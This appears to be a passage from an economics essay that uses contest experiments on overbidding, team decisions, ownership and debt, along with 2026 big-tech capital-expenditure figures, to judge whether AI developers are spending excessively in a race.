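A milder version of this discouragement effect appears in the lottery contest. Two players who both value the prize at 120 spend 30 each. If winning is worth only 60 to one of them, that player spends 13.3 and the other 26.7, so the total falls from 60 to 40. Chowdhury and colleagues report that weaker contestants in experiments also cut back more than stronger ones. In a race, winning the current round is worth less to a follower, who still has a gap to close afterward.

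### Followers who keep spending

Kassab and Xie had 94 people in Montreal run ten races each, against a new opponent every time. In the long races, at least one player started from zero. In the short races, both started with at least eight points. Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, was as follows:

| Position at the start of a round | Equilibrium effort | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
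| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

(The equilibrium figures for players ahead or behind apply to gaps of two points or more. The averages include gaps of one point.)

The order matches the theory, but followers worked much harder than they should have. When they were two points behind, they chose high effort 61% of the time and gave up only 21% of the time. They gave up 53% of the time when four points behind and about 94% of the time when five or more behind. Leaders who were two points ahead also chose high effort 73% of the time. Players who started in the lead won about 95% of their races, so most of the followers' spending achieved nothing.

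Kassab and Xie measure waste as the share of the best possible joint payoff that the players failed to earn. Their figures imply the following spending:

| Race | Lead at the start | Waste in equilibrium | Observed waste | Equilibrium spending | Observed spending | Overbidding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | None | 38% | 27% | 9.6 | 7.8 | −19% |
| Long | 2 points | 0% | 20% | 2.8 | 6.3 | 124% |
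| Long | 4 points | 0% | 14% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 100% |
| Short | None | 17% | 14% | 4.8 | 4.2 | −11% |
| Short | 2 points | 0% | 10% | 1.2 | 3.1 | 157% |
| Short | 4 points | 0% | 6% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 144% |

(Spending is the total for both players. It includes the lost prize in five races that nobody won, which adds about 0.2 per race on average.)

Players spent the most when they started level, but still less than the equilibrium amount. When they started apart, they spent less in total, but at least twice the equilibrium amount for an unequal start.

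Part of this contrast comes from the design. In equilibrium, level players choose high effort, which is also the most they can choose, so mistakes can only lower their spending. Mistakes can only raise a distant follower's spending, because the equilibrium choice there is to spend nothing. The lack of overbidding in level races is therefore weak evidence that evenly matched AI developers would show restraint.

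Other experiments suggest that mistakes matter. In *Asymmetric firms, technology sharing and R&D investment*, subjects chose an investment between 0 and 1,000, so random choices would average 500. When subjects did not share their research, the equilibrium investment was 314 for followers and 780 for leaders. Followers invested more than this and leaders invested less, as quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy decisions, predicts. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied endless races with a series of prizes. According to Kassab and Xie's review of earlier work, their subjects responded less to rule changes than the equilibrium predicts, and quantal response equilibrium largely matched the amounts they invested.

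In an earlier patent-race experiment by Zizzo (2002), where progress was uncertain, leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap in the way theory predicts. But random mistakes cannot easily explain the leaders' effort in Montreal, because someone choosing among the three effort levels at random would average 1, the same as the equilibrium for a leader who is well ahead. These leaders may have been responding sensibly to followers who would not give up.

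*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) reports the same reluctance to quit among 96 Chapman University students who played a game of siege. The attacker needs to win only one battle to collect 50, while the defender has to win every battle to keep an asset. Each battle is an all-pay auction.

Suppose there are three battles and the asset is worth 100 to the defender and 50 to the attacker. In the last battle, the defender can expect to make 50, the difference between the two values. Winning the second battle is therefore worth 50 to each side, and an even fight leaves both with an expected profit of zero. Winning the first battle is then worth nothing to the defender, who should surrender immediately. The same reasoning applies when there are four battles and the asset is worth 150 to the defender.

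| Battles | Value to the defender | Equilibrium spending | Observed spending | Defender should win | Defender won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 81 | 103 | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 0% | 29% |
| 4 | 150 | 0.1 | 91 | 0% | 27% |

(Spending is the average total for both sides, calculated from the average bids and the share of contests that reached each battle.)

When defending was rational, the two sides together spent 27% more than predicted. When the defender should have surrendered, they spent 60 or 91 instead of almost nothing. Defenders bid zero in fewer than 5% of the opening battles they should have conceded, and lost an average of 7.5 in one version and 17.4 in the other. Deck and Sheremeta suggest that some wanted to win for its own sake, while others may have kept fighting because of what they had already spent.

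A trailing AI developer might continue for the same reasons. But the follower in these experiments has only one prize to pursue, whereas a real company might profit from finishing second.

### How much the winner takes

How much it is rational for a firm to spend on pulling ahead depends partly on whether tied firms can both make a profit. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a follower earns nothing. If tied firms split the 100, pulling ahead raises a firm's profit from 50 to 100, and catching up raises it from 0 to 50. If fierce competition leaves tied firms with no profit, pulling ahead raises a firm's profit from 0 to 100, and catching up has no immediate value.

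Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested this logic with pairs of subjects who invested to improve their chance of moving up a technological step. Fiercer competition led level firms to invest more and followers to invest less. The effect on followers was stronger when the game had an 80% chance of ending after each round than when the chance was 10%. With more time, a follower could hope to catch up and then take the lead. In a separate experiment lasting 50 periods, fiercer competition increased total innovation and left fewer pairs level.

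Rational models predict all of these changes, so observing them is not evidence of overbidding. The results suggest that AI developers with similar products and thin profits would have good reason to spend heavily to get ahead.

Two experiments at the University of Zurich compared investment with an exact prediction. In *Competition and Innovation* (Darai, Sacco and Schmutzler, 2010), two or four firms invested in lowering their production costs before they competed for customers. In one type of market, every firm could sell something, while in the other, the firm with the lowest costs could take all the customers. Each session had 20 rounds with changing opponents.

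| Market | Firms | Equilibrium investment | Observed investment | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 2.40 | 2.51 | 5% |
| Shared | 4 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 15% |
| Winner takes all | 2 | 2.62 | 3.10 | 18% |
| Winner takes all | 4 | 1.27 | 2.42 | 91% |

(Average per firm in sessions where the computer calculated the market profits. In the shared market, the equilibrium is for a firm that can invest any amount. Subjects could choose only whole numbers, for which it is 2 in both cases.)

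When subjects also set the prices or quantities, the excess in the winner-takes-all market rose to 35% with two firms and 102% with four. In the shared market, investment was slightly below the equilibrium. Groups of four in the winner-takes-all market lost money on average in every round.

This agrees with the lottery experiments, in which overbidding also rose with the number of players and sharing the prize usually reduced it. Joy of winning may have contributed, but between 10% and 15% of the investments in the winner-takes-all markets were so high that a lower amount would never have been worse, which suggests confusion. Darai and colleagues also found that subjects who set prices above the equilibrium tended to have invested more, as they would if they were too optimistic about their rivals' behavior.

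*Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance* (Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues, 2008), the other Zurich experiment, had 120 students act as firms in groups of six that shared a market. When one firm's research did not help the others, average investment was only 10% above the equilibrium prediction. In one version, firms that started with the lowest costs invested 15% more than predicted, while those with the highest costs invested 2% less. Each extra unit of investment cost more than the last, so the 15% excess raised the low-cost firms' research bill by about a third.

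Followers did not consistently overinvest in this market, unlike in the patent race. Total investment was also about the same whether firms started with equal or unequal costs, as theory predicts for this market. Evidence that close rivals spend more may therefore apply poorly to AI companies if each can keep a profitable share of the business.

### When rivals learn from each other

AI developers can learn from competitors' papers and products, which makes research more productive for the industry but less useful for gaining a lead. Halbheer and colleagues ran a version of their market in which every unit one firm invested also gave each rival the benefit of 0.6 units. Average investment fell from 5.99 to 3.59, but equilibrium investment fell further, from 5.46 to 2.85, so the excess over equilibrium rose from 10% to 26%.

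With equal starting costs, this excess over the equilibrium brought the firms close to the investment that would have earned them the most as a group, because each firm's research now helped the others. That joint optimum was 3.8 to 4.0 per firm, depending on the version, and they invested 3.5 to 3.9. Without spillovers, the joint optimum was only about 0.9, and they invested around 6.

The experiment in *Asymmetric firms, technology sharing and R&D investment* let subjects decide whether to share their results. Sharing reduced equilibrium investment to 226 for both leaders and followers. Subjects invested less when they shared, but still more than the equilibrium predicted.

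Kassab and Xie found that players put in more effort in the round after a spillover. Effort was about 0.3 higher for level players, 0.5 higher for leaders and 1.0 higher for followers. They conclude that receiving outside knowledge encourages people to invest. However, a spillover occurred only when both players had just invested, so the comparison also selects for people who were already determined to compete. The Zurich result is better evidence of cause and effect because the experimenters decided who would receive spillovers.

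### Late rounds and repeated races

Within a single race, people seem to compete harder as the finish approaches. In the version of the siege where it was rational to defend, defenders should have bid 25 on average in each battle, but they bid 26.8 in the first, 32.6 in the second and 39.2 in the third. Attackers should have cut their bids from 25 to 8.3, but they bid 18.0, 13.0 and 17.0.

A similar pattern appears in the tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a certain number of battles ahead. Konrad and Kovenock show in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* that players should concentrate their effort in at most two neighboring positions, where the outcome is most in doubt. In Deck and Sheremeta's experiment, *The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (2018), subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Contrary to the theory, bids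 tended to rise the longer the contest lasted.

Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain near the end. Silipo (2005) let players in a patent race choose between joint and independent research. Kassab and Xie report that players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, but that they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. AI developers that show restraint now might therefore abandon it if they come to believe a decisive breakthrough is close. But these experiments had a known finish line, whereas AI developers may disagree about where the finish is, or whether there is one.

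Playing the same race many times has less consistent effects. In the siege, total spending showed no significant trend over 20 contests, even though subjects switched sides halfway through. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the excess did not shrink in the tug-of-war either. The first battle of a siege is hard to learn from, because subjects can see that it isn't worth fighting only by working backwards from later battles that may never happen.

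Subjects improved more in the other experiments. In Montreal, their choices matched the equilibrium more often in the second half of the session. In Halbheer and colleagues' experiment, the excess fell from 0.81 units the first time subjects played each role to 0.47 the second time. In Darai and colleagues' winner-takes-all market with four firms, the excess was still about 63% in the last five rounds, according to the study's regressions.

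AI developers cannot rerun the race to advanced AI, so how subjects behave in their first few races is probably a better guide than how they behave after 20 races. But developers do get some experience of racing from each new model release.

### Contests that people leave early

People do not overspend in every long contest. In a war of attrition, both sides keep paying until one quits and loses. For example, two companies might sell rival products at a loss until one leaves the market.

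Suppose the prize is worth 120 and each side pays 1 a month to stay in the contest. Staying another month is worthwhile only if there is at least a 1 in 120 chance that the rival will quit during it. In equilibrium, each side therefore has a 1 in 120 chance of quitting each month. Each side then has a 37% chance of being willing to hold out for more than 120 months, spending more than the prize is worth.

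In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp found that laboratory subjects fought less in wars of attrition than theory predicts, possibly because the equilibrium requires people to risk spending more than they could win. In a two-player lottery contest, by contrast, each player's equilibrium spending is only a quarter of the prize, which leaves far more room for overbidding.

The option to wait can also prevent fights. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven (2020) let players fight, flee or wait. Each player knew only their own strength. Under some conditions, theory predicts that weaker players will flee before the others start fighting, which reduces the number of battles. The experiment supported the main predictions, although some players attacked when it was not in their interest.

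A race to develop AI is like a war of attrition in that each company can stop paying at any time. But an AI developer can try to win by spending faster, which gains a company nothing in a war of attrition. The results of attrition experiments are therefore more relevant to how long a company will sell AI at a loss than to how much it will spend on research.

### Matching an AI race to the experiments

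A feature of a race can increase spending without increasing the excess over equilibrium, so the two need separate predictions:

| Feature of the race | Effect on total spending | Effect on the excess | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are nearly level | Higher in winner-takes-all races, no clear change in shared markets | Unclear | Good for spending. Poor for the excess, because level players in Montreal could not exceed the equilibrium. |
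| One rival is well behind | Lower | Higher if the follower can win only by finishing first | Fairly good. The patent race and the siege agree, but followers in a shared market stayed closer to the prediction. |
| Several rivals compete for a single prize | Depends on the contest | Higher | Good. The Zurich market agrees with many lottery experiments. |
| The race has many rounds | Depends on the contest | Higher near the finish | Moderate. The siege and the tug-of-war agree, but the same two researchers ran both. |
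| Rivals can see each other's progress | Lower if followers give up | Probably lower | Weak. None of these race experiments compared visible progress with hidden progress. |
| Rivals learn from each other's research | Lower | Higher as a percentage | Good for spending. Moderate for the excess, which may bring rivals closer to their joint optimum. |

The prediction about visible progress relies mainly on Nelson and Ryvkin's contest with sequential moves, where the excess was small. AI developers can test rivals' released models, but they know much less about unreleased models and research plans. A follower that looks far behind may continue for a reason outsiders can't see, and a leader may keep spending because it is unsure of its lead.

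The leading AI developers and their distant followers therefore need different comparisons. The four-firm Zurich market is the closest experiment to a race among several developers that are near each other and expect one winner. Investment there was about twice the equilibrium. When firms in the same experiment shared the market, the excess was at most 15%, which is the better comparison for developers that expect to share theirs. The patent race and the siege are better comparisons for a company or country that has fallen far behind. The rational amount to spend in those contests can be zero, which may make an overbidding rate impossible to calculate, so it is more useful to ask whether the follower will drop out. Both contests had only two players, however, so they do not show whether a follower would give up sooner against several leaders.

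## Adjusting for companies, governments and large stakes

In a typical contest experiment, a student decides alone and without advice how to spend a few dollars that the experimenter provided. In an AI company, several people decide how to spend billions of dollars, much of it other people's money, and they may have to answer to a board. Some of these differences should make a company overbid less than students do, and others more.

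### Larger prizes

If people's motives and precision stayed fixed in dollar terms, overbidding would vanish as prizes grew, because any joy of winning would become negligible and mistakes too expensive to make. Lim and colleagues' estimate of precision with four players, 0.57 per dollar, shows how quickly this would happen. Suppose three players spend the equilibrium amount and the fourth considers spending double. With a prize of $1.20, doubling would cost the fourth player 4.5 cents of expected profit, and the player would be almost as likely to double as to spend the equilibrium amount. With a prize of $120, doubling would cost $4.50, and the equilibrium choice would be 13 times as likely. With a prize of $12,000, the player would almost never double.

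Real people still make many mistakes when the stakes are high. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi a bonus of up to $1.30 or up to $130 for solving reasoning problems. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus took about 40% longer to answer, but in five of the six tasks their error rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of students offered the smaller one. Depending on the task, 40% to 90% of their answers were still wrong.

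The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, the puzzles that Sheremeta used to measure impulsiveness. Scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That would do little to reduce overbidding, judging by the 188 students in Bruner, Cox and colleagues' *Strategic Thinking in Contests* (2019). The students bid 2 tokens above the equilibrium on average, and those who did better on a six-question version of the test tended to bid less, by about 0.25 tokens for each extra correct answer. On six questions, 0.2 standard deviations is at most 0.6 of an answer, which corresponds to a bid at most about 0.15 tokens lower.

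These puzzles have no opponents, so they are only indirect evidence about contests. Anderson and Stafford varied the prize in an actual lottery contest, which subjects played once. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, list the results:

| Players | Overbidding, prize of 20 | Overbidding, prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 79% |
| 3 | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 140% | 88% |
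| 5 | 256% | 202% |
| 10 | 194% | 146% |

(The endowment equaled the prize in both cases.)

The rate was lower with the larger prize for every group size except three. But only 31 people competed for the small prize and 47 for the large one, and doubling a small prize is a weak test of the effect of large stakes. Enke and colleagues also cite experiments on other strategic games in which higher stakes often led more people to make the equilibrium choice. Larger stakes are therefore a reason to lower the forecast for AI developers, though the evidence doesn't show by how much. Any figure for a contest worth billions is an extrapolation from much smaller prizes.

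### Deciding as a team

A large investment usually needs several people to agree, and one of them may notice a mistake. *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?* (Sheremeta and Zhang, 2009) compared individuals with two-person teams whose members could chat before bidding. Teams bid 25% less than individuals, differed less from one another and earned more. They also made safer choices between simple lotteries, which may explain some of the gap in bids. According to Sheremeta and Zhang, the teams learned to bid less by talking and negotiating.

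A 25% cut in spending would still leave a large excess in many contests. In the studies Sheremeta reviewed in 2013, the median overbidding rate with four players was 90%. If each player spent 25% less, the rate would fall to 43%, and the four together would still spend 107% of the prize.

A single exchange of advice reduced bids much less in the experiment by Bruner and colleagues. Each student first bid alone in a two-player contest for 8 tokens, worth $4, where the equilibrium bid is 2. The students then formed pairs that competed against other pairs. Partners sent each other a suggested bid and a message explaining it, then each entered a final bid. The computer chose one of the two final bids. Each partner paid that bid, and each received 8 tokens if the pair won. The average bid was 4.01 alone, 3.97 in the suggestions and 3.80 after reading the partner's advice, which is 90% above the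 equilibrium. Partners could not negotiate, and nobody learned the result of any contest until the end.

Two research assistants independently classified the students' 188 messages, looking for those that focused on winning without weighing the cost, such as "let's bet it all to make sure we win". One counted 22 and the other 29. After adjusting for beliefs, attitudes to risk and other measures, Bruner and colleagues found that the students who wrote these messages suggested bidding about 2.4 tokens more than others did, and had bid about 1.9 more when alone. The link held even after adjusting for bids in a contest with no prize. However, some people may enjoy winning only when there is something to win, and a contest with no prize would miss that motive.

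The average suggestion exceeded the equilibrium by 2 tokens, and this group was too small to explain most of that excess. It made up 12% to 15% of the students, and each member added 2.4 tokens, which accounts for 0.3 to 0.4 tokens. Some students might also have decided to bid high first and then written about winning to justify the bid.

Far more messages, 139 by one assistant's count and 85 by the other's, discussed both costs and benefits. The students who wrote them did not bid significantly less than the rest. On average, students expected an individual opponent to bid 3.87, and the most profitable reply to that is about 1.7, less than half of what they bid. They were aware of the trade-off but didn't calculate it correctly. A company that employs analysts to do the calculation should therefore overspend less than one whose executives only exchange arguments. A board paper that discusses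 costs and benefits is weak evidence that the company is spending the right amount.

### Contests between groups

Groups can also compete by having each member decide separately how much to contribute. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, found that such groups spent substantially more than individuals, who themselves spent well above the equilibrium amount. Groups spent even more when members could punish one another. In theory, neither group size nor the option to punish should have affected spending.

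A group's size should not affect its total spending if every member of the winning group receives V and pays only for their own contribution. Each member then faces the same trade-off as a single player in the lottery contest, except that the chance of winning depends on the group's total spending. Because members ignore what a win is worth to their teammates, two equally matched groups each spend V/4 in total, whether they have one member or ten.

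A leader who decided for the whole group would count the prize's value to every member. With three members, that value is 3V, so two such leaders competing against each other would each spend 3V/4. The results therefore apply differently to a company run by such a leader. In the ordinary winner-take-all version of Sylwestrzak's team contest, teams spent 448% more than the equilibrium for members who decide separately, but only 83% more than the 750 tokens that a leader would spend.

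An AI company sets its research budget centrally, so the 83% figure is the better comparison, and the extra spending by groups doesn't justify a higher budget forecast. Part of that extra spending is cooperation between teammates. The group experiments are more relevant to what employees contribute voluntarily, such as working evenings and weekends. Coworkers' disapproval of anyone leaving early could have the same effect as the punishments in Abbink and colleagues' game.

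Loyalty may still affect the people who set the budget. In a review of group contests, Sheremeta reports overspending in almost all studies and lists identification with the group and a preference for helping its members among the possible causes. An executive with these feelings might overspend on the company's behalf, but the comparison between groups and individuals can't show how strong this effect would be.

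### Choosing to compete

Experimenters usually assign everybody to a contest, whereas people choose to found AI companies, and those who do may be unusually confident or keen to win. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's theory, overconfidence encourages people to enter contests. In Sheremeta's two-stage contest, the players who reached the final spent more than average. Both findings suggest that founders would overinvest more than the students in experiments.

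However, people who choose to compete can also stop. In each of 50 rounds, Morgan and colleagues let subjects either enter a lottery contest or take a fixed payment. Everyone then saw how much people had earned from each option. When the prize was small, too many subjects entered at first and spent too much. Both entry and spending fell over time but remained above the equilibrium, and the entrants earned about 5% less than they would have from the fixed payment. When the prize was large, too few subjects entered. With practice, those who did enter spent close to the equilibrium amount, and they earned about 10% more than the people who stayed out.

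Free entry kept losses small but did not always correct behavior. People who did badly also did not reliably leave. For example, women earned less than men in the contest but entered just as often.

Firms can make healthy profits while all of them overbid. Suppose that firms can compete for a prize of 120 or earn 7 elsewhere. In equilibrium, four firms enter, spend 22.5 each and expect to make 7.5. If all of them overbid by 20%, they spend 27 each and expect to make only 3, so one leaves. The remaining three still overbid by 20%, which now means spending 32 each, but they expect to make 8, so they stay. Their total spending is 96, more than the 90 that four rational firms would spend. Profits among the surviving AI developers would likewise be poor evidence that they had spent rationally.

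Experienced managers may differ from both founders and students. Practice should reduce their mistakes, as it gradually does for students, but having to win promotions could select for people who like to compete. The student experiments can't show which effect is larger. Experiments on how rankings affect finance professionals measured risk-taking instead of contest spending.

### Other people's money

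An AI developer with billions from investors might seem comparable to a student with a large endowment. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, give the figures for the experiment in which a medium budget produced the highest bids. Students competed in groups of three for a prize of 180 over 25 rounds, and the equilibrium bid was always 40:

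| Budget per round | Average bid | Overbidding rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.4 | 16% |
| 180 | 69.5 | 74% |
| 540 | 45.9 | 15% |

Excess bidding was not statistically significant with the largest budget. Mistakes alone would have kept bids rising with the budget, but bids fell, which fits the idea that people who feel richer care less about the prize.

It is uncertain whether investors' capital has the same effect. The students could keep whatever they didn't spend, so a larger budget made them personally richer, but executives can't keep unspent capital. A large investment might therefore give executives more room for mistakes without making them less eager to win, in which case overbidding would keep rising with the budget. But companies have to persuade investors to provide the money, and Price and Sheremeta found that subjects spent less when they had earned their endowment.

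Ownership also changes how much joy of winning matters. Suppose that the person running a company owns a fraction g of it, and that victory brings a personal satisfaction worth w that the other shareholders don't share. If the company spends x and wins with probability p, this person's expected payoff is

g · (V · p − x) + w · p

Dividing by g shows that the person spends as if the prize were V + w/g. If all the competitors are alike, the overbidding rate is w/(gV). For a prize of $100 billion, someone with 2% of the shares (g = 0.02) overbids by 50% if winning itself is worth $1 billion to them (w). A sole owner would overbid by that much only if winning were worth $50 billion. This is only arithmetic, and real executives may have little freedom to act on such feelings, but it weakens the argument that joy of winning must be negligible when the prize is huge.

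### Boards, lenders and bankruptcy

Laboratory subjects who lose money in one round usually receive a new endowment for the next. A company that keeps losing money will eventually run out unless someone provides more. Investors can refuse, lenders can demand repayment, and a board can replace the chief executive. These checks should reduce repeated overspending, so the later rounds of experiments with students may exaggerate how long companies would keep overspending. The checks offer less protection against a single very large mistake.

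The effect of founder control is harder to predict. A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore the board, which should allow more overspending, but one who also owns a large part of the company bears more of the cost. The formula above therefore implies that the risk of overspending is greatest when someone has firm control but a small financial stake.

Debt can increase spending before it restrains it. In the earlier example, four firms compete for a prize of 120. If a losing firm goes bankrupt and its lenders absorb half of what it spent, each firm spends 31.3 in equilibrium instead of 22.5, an increase of 39%. Total spending is 125, more than the prize is worth, yet the owners of each firm expect to make 10.4. The lenders together lose about 47. Lenders who foresaw this would charge more or refuse to lend, so the problem is worst when they are too optimistic about the borrower's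 chances. An observer could easily mistake this spending for the overbidding seen in laboratory experiments, even though the owners make no mistakes and have no special desire to win.

### Evidence from drug companies

Overbidding can rarely be detected in data from real companies, because it is measured against the equilibrium bid, which the data do not include. Sheremeta notes that effort is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, so most field studies test whether results change in the direction theory predicts.

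Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, had unusually good data on effort because ten large pharmaceutical companies gave them more than 17 years of internal records on individual research programs. People in the industry often described drug research as a race in which companies matched their rivals' spending. If that were true, a company would have spent more on a program after its rivals increased their spending.

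Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that companies responded to their rivals' spending. Spending was only weakly correlated across companies, and that correlation disappeared after accounting for shared scientific opportunities. Unexpected changes in one company's spending were not associated with changes in another's. Each company's spending on a program was very stable from year to year, and companies differed consistently from one another. A company's research productivity also tended to be higher when its rivals made more discoveries, which suggests that companies learned from each other. In a pure winner-take-all race, a rival's success should have left less to discover.

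These results are evidence against a spiral in which each increase in spending provokes another, but they are much weaker evidence about the level of spending. In a two-player lottery contest at equilibrium, a firm has no reason to react when its rival spends slightly more, because the gain from another unit of its own spending hardly changes. Rivals' spending could therefore be uncorrelated whether they were competing rationally or consistently spending 50% too much. Cockburn and Henderson similarly note that theory allows many patterns of strategic behavior. They do not claim to know whether the industry did too much research, and conclude only that the more extreme predictions of waste probably describe it poorly.

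The study is a reason to forecast less overinvestment by AI companies if they resemble drug companies, but the resemblance is limited. The data cover the search for promising drugs but not the clinical trials that follow. A drug company can also spread its research over many diseases, so losing one race may not threaten the whole business. Leading AI developers often sell similar general-purpose systems to the same customers, so they have more reason to watch a particular rival.

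### Governments

There is much less evidence on governments. Abbink and colleagues designed their experiment with social and political conflict in mind, but a student group has no treasury, army or voters. A government can raise taxes to continue a race that would bankrupt a company, and the officials in charge pay only a tiny part of the bill. If they want the prestige of winning, they have even less reason to limit spending than an executive with few shares. These are reasons to expect more overspending, but they come from theory.

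The equilibrium is also harder to define for a country. Suppose two countries with 300 million citizens each are in a race, and winning would be worth $100 to every citizen of the winning country. If citizens funded the race through voluntary donations and cared only about their own money, each country would raise a total of $25 in equilibrium. A government acting for all of its citizens would spend $7.5 billion. Heavy public spending could therefore be rational for a country even if no citizen would choose to pay for it alone.

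Some evidence suggests that poorer competitors fight harder. Baik and colleagues describe a theory by Hirshleifer in which each side divides its resources between production and conflict. The poorer side may put more into conflict because it has less to gain from production, and so take a larger share of the spoils than its wealth would suggest. Durham and co-authors found support for this in the laboratory. Miguel and co-authors found that conflict in sub-Saharan Africa increased when low rainfall reduced incomes. A government with fewer resources might likewise put more of them into an AI race than its budget would suggest, but violence after a drought is only distantly comparable to funding a research program.

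## Judging whether actual AI spending is excessive

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, much of it for AI. Whether that exceeds the equilibrium level depends on how much they would gain by winning, which nobody has measured. The same total could come from rational firms competing for a very valuable prize or from firms overbidding for a smaller one.

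### The figures

Companies report this kind of spending as capital expenditure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, give these figures from the companies' latest results:

| Company | Spent, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
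| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 630–660 | 720–740 |

(Billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.)

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year. An S&P analyst cited in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) forecasts that spending on technology infrastructure as a whole will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

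Estimates of AI spending depend on what they include. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a July estimate that put the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending near $800 billion, counting finance leases and customers' prepayments. Some of that money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter. The figures leave out research salaries and the spending of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power.

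Physical capacity is growing quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But capacity would grow the same way whether companies were building to serve customers or to beat one another.

### From spending to the prize

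If n firms in a lottery contest overbid at a rate of r and spend a total of T, the prize must be worth

V = T · n / [(n − 1)(1 + r)]

Taking T as $730 billion, the middle of the 2026 forecasts, gives these results:

| Firms | Overbidding rate | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | $973 billion |
| 4 | 72%, the median of all results in Sheremeta's 2013 review | $566 billion |
| 4 | 90%, the median with four players | $512 billion |
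| 2 | None | $1,460 billion |
| 2 | 51%, the median with two players | $967 billion |

The $730 billion could come from four rational firms or from two firms that overbid by 51%, competing for prizes of almost the same value. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell which row is correct.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If the prize is worth $500 billion, four firms spending $730 billion are overbidding by 95%. If it is worth $2 trillion, they are spending 51% less than the equilibrium. The verdict therefore needs an estimate of the prize that doesn't come from the spending itself. (Gan's fitted model has the same difficulty, since it infers the strength of the contest from how fast labs are going.)

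To distinguish no overbidding from 72% overbidding with four firms, the estimate would have to be accurate to within about 30%. AI revenue is much less predictable than that. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei considered the possibility that Anthropic's revenue would grow fivefold a year instead of tenfold. After two years, tenfold growth would produce four times as much revenue as fivefold growth.

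The assumption that the contest lasts a single year matters as much as the overbidding rate. If the four firms spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and the race then ends, the implied prize is $2.3 trillion with no overbidding and $1.3 trillion with 72% overbidding.

The calculation also assumes that the losers get nothing for their money. About 65% of Alphabet's recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centers, which last longer. If half of the $730 billion would pay for itself by serving customers, whoever wins the race, then only $365 billion is contest spending, and the implied prizes fall to $487 billion and $283 billion.

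### Executives on spending too much and too little

Several of the largest spenders think building too little is more dangerous than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" for his company, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He argued that the infrastructure would be widely useful even if Alphabet overinvested. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of the need to invest early, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

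Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports his view that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but moving too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three.

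Amodei fears the opposite error, buying computing power too early. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for a boom in mid-2027 and the boom came a year later. He therefore accepts that the company may be unable to meet all the demand for its systems. Both men could be right about their own companies, because Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta's survival does not depend on AI.

A company can also act rationally and still expect to build more capacity than it needs. Suppose it loses $3 in profit for each unit of capacity it lacks and $1 for each idle unit. It should keep building until there is a 75% chance that it has more than it needs. At that point, another unit has a 25% chance of gaining $3 and a 75% chance of losing $1, so it adds nothing on average. So idle data centers in 2028 would not prove that companies had spent irrationally in 2026.

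The same reasoning can still lead the companies as a group to overspend, because when one company runs short of capacity, some of the customers it turns away go to a rival. If 2 of the 3 units of lost profit move to the rival, a shortage costs the group only 1, the same as an idle unit of capacity. The group would then do best to stop building when the chance of having too much reaches 50%. Each executive could be right that underbuilding is the larger risk for their own company, even though all the companies would gain from an agreement to build less.

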